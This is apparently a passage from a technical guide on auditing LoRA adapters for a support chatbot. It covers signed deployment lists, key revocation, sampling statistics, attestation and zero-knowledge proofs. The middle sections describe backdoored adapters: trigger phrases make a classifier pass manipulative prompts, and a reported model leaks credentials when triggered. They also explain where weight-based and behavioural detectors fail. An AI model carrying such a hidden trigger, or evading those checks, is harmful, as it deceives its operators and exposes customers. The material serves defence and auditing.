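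The company sometimes needs to roll back to an older adapter quickly, as it did on 20 August. If the servers refused all lower adapter versions, they would block planned rollbacks as well as an attacker's. Instead, the approvers sign a new deployment list that has a higher number and names the older adapter. The company can then return to version 6 with list 57, but an attacker can't do so with the older list 40. Version 6 still needs a valid approval, so the company shouldn't let the previous version's approval expire on the day a new version goes live.

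**Revoked keys.** Suppose a thief copies a signing key on 1 August and the company finds out on 15 August. The company should reject every signature from 1 August onwards, because starting from 15 August would accept two weeks of the thief's signatures. It should also reject any signature whose date no outside party can confirm. An adapter signed on 3 June remains acceptable if an outside log or timestamp confirms the date. If nobody knows when the theft happened, the company should use the last date on which it can show the key was safe as the cutoff.

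Keyless signing leaves no long-lived key to revoke. If someone takes over the release job's account, the company has to reject that identity's signatures for the affected period and search the transparency log for everything signed under it. With or without a long-lived key, the approvers should also sign a new deployment list that leaves out the affected adapters. The new list blocks those adapters even if a server's verification software doesn't check for revoked keys.

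An auditor should judge a past load by the information available on that day. A server that loaded the thief's adapter on 5 August may have followed every rule, even though customers received answers from a harmful adapter. The auditor needs the date of the theft to identify the affected answers and the date of the revocation notice to judge whether staff acted correctly. The company should therefore keep every revocation notice and past deployment list.

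### Checking a random sample of servers

An auditor can also compare the deployment log with what servers are running now. If a fraction p of the servers run an unapproved adapter, n independent checks of randomly chosen servers will all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 1%, the auditor wants this probability to be at most 5%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.07

She therefore needs 299 checks, which give her a 95.05% chance of finding at least one unapproved adapter. With 298 checks, the chance is just under 95%.

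The calculation assumes that each check is equally likely to select any server and that the checks are independent. The auditor therefore has to pick servers from a complete list with a random number generator, and allow the same server to be picked twice. The calculation no longer applies if she lets the operations team choose or leaves out a data centre. It also assumes that the share of servers with unapproved adapters stays at 1% during the audit, but an operator who hears about the first check could replace those adapters before the second.

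The most doubtful assumption is that a check always detects an unapproved adapter. If it detects only 80% of them, she needs 373 checks. If she only requests each server's adapter digest, a compromised server can return the approved digest, and no number of checks will help. Hardware attestation makes the response more trustworthy if it covers the adapter.

In a small fleet, the auditor needs fewer checks if she never checks the same server twice. If 10 of 1,000 servers run an unapproved adapter, checking 258 different servers at random gives her a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. The company in the example has only 40 servers, so a single unapproved one is 2.5% of the fleet. She would need to sample 38 servers for a 95% chance of including it, so she might as well check all 40.

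Even if 299 checks find no unapproved adapter, some servers may still be running one. If one server in a thousand is, 299 checks have about a 26% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance requires 2,995 checks. The sample also covers only the time of the audit, so the auditor still needs the deployment log for 20 August.

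## What a valid record leaves unverified, and stronger evidence

Suppose another customer disputes an answer from 21 August that promised her a refund after 90 days. According to the logs, version 7 produced it. Every digest matches and every signature is valid, so the auditor knows which file ran and who vouched for it, but not why version 7 gave that answer or whether everything the signers stated was true.

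### What can be wrong when every signature is valid

The cause may be conversations about 90-day refunds that someone planted in the training data before the company took its snapshot. The auditor can search the snapshot for "90 days", but she knows to look for that phrase only because of the complaint.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, compared attacks and defences under the same conditions and found that even entirely harmless training examples can weaken the safety training of instruction-tuned models. A company that trains an adapter on such a model should therefore check afterwards whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

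The training record may be false, for example if the contractor secretly added 500 conversations. The statement that every customer consented may also be false, but the auditor can test it. She picks random positions in the dataset, asks the company for the conversation at each position and its Merkle proof, and checks for the customer's consent. The proof prevents the company from substituting a different conversation. As with the sample of servers, 299 picks give a 95% chance of finding a problem that affects 1% of the conversations.

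The evaluation may be accurate but uninformative. Version 7 answered 1,924 of 2,000 questions correctly, or 96.2%. If 80 of the questions were about refunds and all 76 wrong answers were to those questions, version 7 got only 4 refund questions right. Rare faults are harder to catch. If a fault affects one conversation in 10,000, a random test of 2,000 conversations has only an 18% chance of including a single case.

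Another adapter may also have contributed. Suppose the base model scores "declined" 1.0 points above "approved" for a certain request, and version 7 and the formal-tone adapter each narrow the gap by 0.6. With either adapter alone, "declined" still scores 0.4 higher. If their effects add up, "approved" scores 0.2 higher when both are active. A company with a hundred adapters has 4,950 possible pairs, too many to test realistically, so it should let servers load only the combinations it has tested.

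### Looking for hidden behaviour

Adapters can also carry hidden behaviour that appears only under particular conditions and that ordinary tests can miss. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, tried to find it in two ways, by running the adapter on chosen inputs and by measuring its weights without running it.

The main experiment used 34 rank-16 adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B that labeled each prompt as harmless or as an attempt to manipulate a model. Four adapters were clean. The other 30 tended to label manipulative prompts as harmless when a trigger phrase came first. On ordinary prompts, the altered adapters averaged about 95% to 97% accuracy and a clean one scored 96%, so an accuracy test wouldn't have distinguished them.

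**Testing behaviour.** Lelle added each of 21 phrases to the start of manipulative prompts and counted how often the adapter called the prompts harmless. One score averaged the results over all the phrases, and the other picked out phrases with an unusually strong effect. Lelle reports the results as an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen altered adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

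The AUC was 1.000 whether the phrases included the trigger or only similar phrases. With neither, it fell to about 0.92. In that case, with the threshold just high enough to flag none of the four clean adapters, the two scores caught 25 and 26 of the 30 altered ones. The hidden behaviour was unreliable in the adapters they missed.

A different trigger was harder to find. Lelle trained three altered adapters with it and tested them without any similar phrases. The score for unusual phrases did not distinguish them from a clean adapter. The average score flagged two and was borderline for the third.

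**Measuring weights.** For each of the 196 matrices that an adapter changed, Lelle calculated the size of the update BA, adjusted for the matrix's dimensions, and measured how much these sizes varied within the adapter. This takes less than a second on an ordinary processor and requires no guess about the trigger. The AUC was again 1.000, but the lowest-scoring altered adapter was only about 1% above the highest-scoring clean one.

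The weight measurement stopped working on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen. With 4 clean and 19 altered adapters, its AUC was about 0.65. The best of the 19 weight statistics Lelle tried reached 0.70 and caught 9 of the 19 altered adapters without flagging a clean one. The random seed used in training affected the measurement more than the hidden behaviour did. The threshold also depended on the adapter's rank. The threshold set for rank 16 missed every altered adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32.

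The behavioural threshold transferred better. Without adjustment, it flagged all six altered 7B adapters in a small test and passed the clean one. It also flagged all three altered adapters for Llama 3.2 1B.

These results rest on very few clean adapters. If a threshold is the highest score among four clean adapters, a fifth one trained the same way has a one in five chance of exceeding it. To reduce that chance to 5%, the company would need 19 clean adapters, which would take about 86 hours to train at version 7's pace.

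Version 7 also differs from the study's adapters in the answers it gives and the matrices it changes. The study's adapters gave one-word answers, so Lelle could count the wrong ones automatically. A support assistant writes whole paragraphs, and the auditor may not know which harmful answer to look for. The study's adapters changed seven kinds of matrix, and the hidden behaviour depended mainly on the kinds outside the attention step. When Lelle replaced the output of one of these kinds in four layers with a clean adapter's output, the trigger's success rate fell from 73% to 3%. Doing the same with the value projections, which are part of the attention step, never brought the rate below 47%. That comparison used only one altered adapter, but version 7 changes only query and value projections, so its weights may not show the pattern that Lelle measured.

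Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) report much better results from weights in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*. They calculate five statistics for each of the four attention projections and train a simple classifier on the resulting 20 numbers. It correctly classified every unseen adapter on three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. This is consistent with Lelle's failure at 7 billion, because these models were smaller and the classifier combined many statistics. But version 7 has no update to two of the four projections, so half of the 20 numbers would be missing. The company could use either method to decide which adapters to examine more closely, but a clean result wouldn't prove that version 7 has no backdoor.

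### Provenance and testing

Help Net Security reports that October 2026 guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA advises companies to "establish provenance before behavior". Testing alone can't identify a file, because versions 6 and 7 could give identical answers to all 2,000 test questions and still differ on the next one. Comparing their digests would tell them apart immediately.

Establishing provenance first makes sense because a test result is useful only if the auditor knows which file was tested. But identifying a file doesn't establish how it behaves. Cisco (2026) points out that even if you know who released a model, you don't necessarily know everything it came from.

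Neither kind of check is reliable enough alone. Help Net Security also describes an experiment in which the security company ProjectDiscovery put a backdoor into a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. When the model was used as a coding assistant, its trigger caused it to leak project credentials. The researchers warned that "almost nothing you run today would notice" such a model. A signature would have exposed the change if someone had made it after signing, but not if the signer had made it beforehand.

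Microsoft and NVIDIA therefore also recommend controls that work while the model is running, such as output moderation and human oversight. For the support assistant, the company could send any answer that promises a refund above its real limit to an employee before the customer sees it. This would have stopped the answer of 21 August, whatever its cause.

### Repeating the training

The most direct way to check a training record is to train the adapter again. If the auditor uses only the declared inputs and gets a file with version 7's digest, those inputs are enough to produce version 7.

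She still has to inspect the inputs, including the training container, where the contractor could have hidden his 500 conversations. She also needs access to the customers' conversations, a trustworthy machine and about four and a half hours on the same type of graphics processor.

The main difficulty is getting an exact match, because the order in which numbers are added can change how the sum rounds. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01. A graphics processor divides a long sum among many threads and may combine their results in whatever order they finish, so small differences build up over the run.

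PyTorch has a setting that makes it use repeatable methods and stop with an error where none exists. The setting can slow training, and the auditor still needs the same processor type and library versions. Before training version 8, the company should run a short job twice with this setting and compare the digests.

Without an exact match, the auditor has to decide how close is close enough. If the two runs began with different random numbers, she can't compare A and B separately, because many pairs of matrices have the same product:

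BA = (BM⁻¹)(MA)

This holds for any invertible matrix M with r rows and columns. She should compare the products BA, which determine what the adapter does.

Even then, a tolerance wide enough to allow for honest variation may also let tampering through. In Lelle's 7B adapters, changing the seed shifted the weight measurement by up to twelve times the average shift from the hidden behaviour. Runs with the same seed should be closer together, but the auditor would have to repeat the job several times to find out how close.

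The company can reduce the computation needed for a repeat by saving the state of the training at regular intervals. If version 7's job used batches of 64 conversations, one pass took 16,384 steps. Saving every 1,024 steps divides the run into 16 segments of about 17 minutes each. Each saved state takes up less than 100 MB and contains the adapter and the running averages that the training method uses. The contractor signs the digests of all the states before the auditor chooses which segments to repeat.

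Rounding differences have less time to grow in a short segment. But if the contractor added data in only one of the 16 segments, repeating four at random has a 25% chance of including that segment.

### Training under hardware attestation

Hardware attestation provides evidence from the original run, so nobody has to reproduce it. A trainer could use it like this:

1. A protected machine starts a training program whose measurement the auditor already knows.
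2. The program copies the base, the dataset and the settings into protected memory, hashes them there and trains from those copies.
3. It hashes the finished adapter and writes all the digests into a record.
4. The processor signs a report containing the program's measurement and the record's digest.

Reports from AMD and Intel processors have a 64-byte data field, just enough for a 32-byte nonce and a SHA-256 digest. The processor's signature links the record to the program that wrote it. If that program is sound, the report proves that the program produced version 7 from the listed inputs. Rounding differences don't matter, and the auditor doesn't have to see the conversations.

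Somebody still has to read the program, because if it can download more data during the run without recording it, the contractor can still add his 500 conversations. The graphics processor needs its own attestation, because most of the calculation happens there. Like any attestation, the evidence also relies on the chip keys staying secret. The contractor could also run the approved program ten times with different seeds and hand over the adapter he prefers. To prevent this, the company should record the start of every job in an outside log.

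The machine has to encrypt data on its way to the graphics processor, which takes time. Version 7's base and dataset total about 18 GB, so even at 1 GB per second, transferring them once would add only 18 seconds to a run of four and a half hours. The larger expenses would probably be suitable hardware and writing a training program small enough for an auditor to review. The company has to prepare all this before training starts, so it is too late for version 7. The auditor can still repeat that training if the company has kept the inputs.

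### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement about secret numbers is true without revealing the numbers. The prover usually publishes a commitment to them first. The following papers apply the idea to adapters or fine-tuned models, and two of them have almost the same name:

- Roy, Potash and Villagra (2025), in *ZKLoRA*, prove that the owner of a secret adapter calculated its outputs correctly for particular inputs.
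- Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, later renamed VeriLoRA, prove that a trainer carried out individual training steps correctly.
- Shang and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks*, prove that a fine-tuned model differs from its base only within a stated limit.

| Paper | What the figures cover | Time to prove | Time to verify | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
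| Roy and colleagues | One adapted matrix in Llama 3.1 8B, with 15 pieces of text | 47.7 after a set-up of 57.4, with no unit given | 1–2 seconds | Not reported |
| Liao and colleagues | One training step on one example, for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122–249 seconds, plus 156–554 seconds for commitments | 1.9–3.7 seconds | 136–233 MB of commitments |
| Shang and Chen | A whole model with 7 billion parameters | 8.2 minutes | 0.31 seconds | 3.8 MB |

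**Proving an adapter's outputs.** Roy and colleagues consider a buyer who wants to try an adapter before its owner hands over the weights. The buyer runs the base model. At each adapted matrix W, she sends the input x to the owner, who returns BAx. She adds this to Wx and continues. Afterwards, the owner proves that each BAx was computed with the secret matrices B and A.

Version 7 has 64 adapted matrices, so checking the proofs would take one to two minutes. If the paper's other times are in seconds, set-up would take about an hour, and creating the proofs one after another would then take about 51 minutes.

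Roy and colleagues' protocol ensures correct arithmetic only on the inputs that the buyer tried, although they say it ensures that the adapter "works as claimed". The buyer has to judge the answers herself, and an adapter with hidden behaviour could pass. An outside auditor learns even less. The protocol has no commitment to the base model's calculations, so the auditor can't tell whether x came from the named base. Roy and colleagues leave this for future work.

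The exchange can also reveal the adapter. The proofs hide A and B, but the buyer sees x and BAx. With 4,096 independent inputs to one of version 7's matrices, she could solve for BA, apart from rounding errors. The owner therefore has to limit how much text the buyer can try.

Liao and colleagues come closest to proving where an adapter came from. For each training step, they prove the model's calculation on a training example, the calculation of how the weights should change, and the change itself. Anyone who checked a proof of the complete run would not need to trust the contractor's machine.

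The time and storage required rule this out for version 7. At the 122 seconds measured for a 3-billion-parameter model, proving one pass through 1,048,576 conversations would take about four years on one graphics processor, not counting the time to create the commitments. Checking the proofs one at a time would take more than three weeks, and the commitments would fill about 142 TB if each step needed a new set. The company would also have to prove that the hidden training examples came from the dataset with the declared Merkle root.

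**Proving a limited change.** Shang and Chen can restrict the size of the change, its rank, or the number of entries that change. Their rank proof turns each matrix into a polynomial. For example, this change has rank 1, because its second row is three times its first:

| | |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 |

Its polynomial is 1 + 2Y + 3X + 6XY, which equals (1 + 3X)(1 + 2Y). The verifier chooses a random point only after the prover has committed to the matrices and the two factors. At X = 2 and Y = 5, the polynomial is 1 + 10 + 6 + 60 = 77 and the factors give 7 × 11 = 77. If the last entry of the matrix were 7 instead of 6, the change would have rank 2, the polynomial would equal 87 at that point, and the check would fail.

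A change of rank 16 needs 16 such pairs of factors. Real proofs use whole numbers from a very large range, so a false claim has almost no chance of passing at a random point. The proof for one matrix and a rank limit of 8 takes 4 to 10 KB, and the verifier checks it in about 5 milliseconds. Shang and Chen say the whole-model proof combines thousands of such parts. Checking 2,000 of them separately would take at least 10 seconds, so the reported 0.31 seconds must depend on checking many together.

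The size proof is weaker than Shang and Chen claim. The verifier adds up all the entries of the change with random plus and minus signs, repeats this many times, and rejects the model if any total exceeds a threshold. They say this test catches any change more than 10% over the limit. But for the error rate they report, their formula sets the threshold at roughly eight times the limit. A change 10% over the limit can produce totals that are typically only 1.1 times the limit, so it would almost always pass.

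Shang and Chen acknowledge that their proofs don't certify behaviour, but they argue that malicious changes usually need a larger update or a higher rank. They suggest setting the size limit at two to three times the size of an ordinary update. Lelle's results suggest that limits on size and rank would stop few malicious changes. The altered adapters had the same rank as the clean ones, and for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, their average update to each kind of matrix was at most 2.9% larger.

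### When a low-rank proof is useful

An auditor who has version 7 as a separate file doesn't need a proof of limited change. The base folder's root digest shows that W is the publisher's matrix. In the adapter file, each A has 16 rows and each B has 16 columns, so the rank of BA is at most 16. She can also calculate the size of the update on a laptop. The server's load record still has to show that the server used the base and adapter folders she hashed.

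After a merge, no separate base remains to hash. If the auditor can see the merged weights, she can subtract the base or repeat the merge, so a proof adds little. A proof becomes useful when the weights are secret, for example when the company sells access to a merged model but won't show customers the weights. A customer could then use the proof to confirm that the model differs from a public base only by a change of rank 16 or less.

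But an ordinary merge would fail this test. When the company merges version 7 in bfloat16, the difference between the merged matrix and W is 2BA plus rounding errors. The rounding errors aren't low-rank, so the difference will usually have a rank far above 16. The company would have to store the merged weights with enough digits to make the sums exact, or find a proof that allows for small errors.

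The customer also needs evidence that the model in the proof is the one answering her questions. The proof covers a committed set of weights, but the company could run a different set. Hardware attestation could link the committed weights to the running model. Shang and Chen assume that the base model's commitment is correct, and it differs from the OMS root digest, so she should compute it herself from the public files. Their rank proof relies on a secret from its set-up, and anyone who kept a copy could forge proofs. Other methods avoid the secret but produce larger proofs that take longer to check.

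### Failures and the evidence that reveals them

| What is wrong | Evidence that could reveal it | What could still hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Planted conversations in the declared data | A search of the snapshot, and test questions on the affected policy | Nobody knows which policy to check |
| Harmless training that weakened the model's refusals | The same harmful requests, before and after training | Requests that the test leaves out |
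| Undeclared training data | An exact repeat of the training, or an attested run | Extra data inside a container or program that nobody inspected |
| A false statement about customers' consent | Consent records for randomly chosen conversations | Forged consent records |
| A test that conceals a weak topic | Results for each topic, and a new test by someone independent | Faults too rare to appear in the test |
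| Hidden behaviour in the adapter | Behavioural probes, and weight measurements calibrated on similar clean adapters | A trigger unlike any of the probes, in a model where weight measurements don't work |
| A harmful combination of adapters | A test of the exact combination and scales in the load record | Conversations that the test leaves out |
| Extra changes in a merged model | Repeating the merge, or a low-rank proof if the weights are secret | With the proof alone, any harmful change within its limits |
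| A server that ran a different adapter | The load record, supported by hardware attestation that covers the adapter | A stolen chip key or physical tampering |
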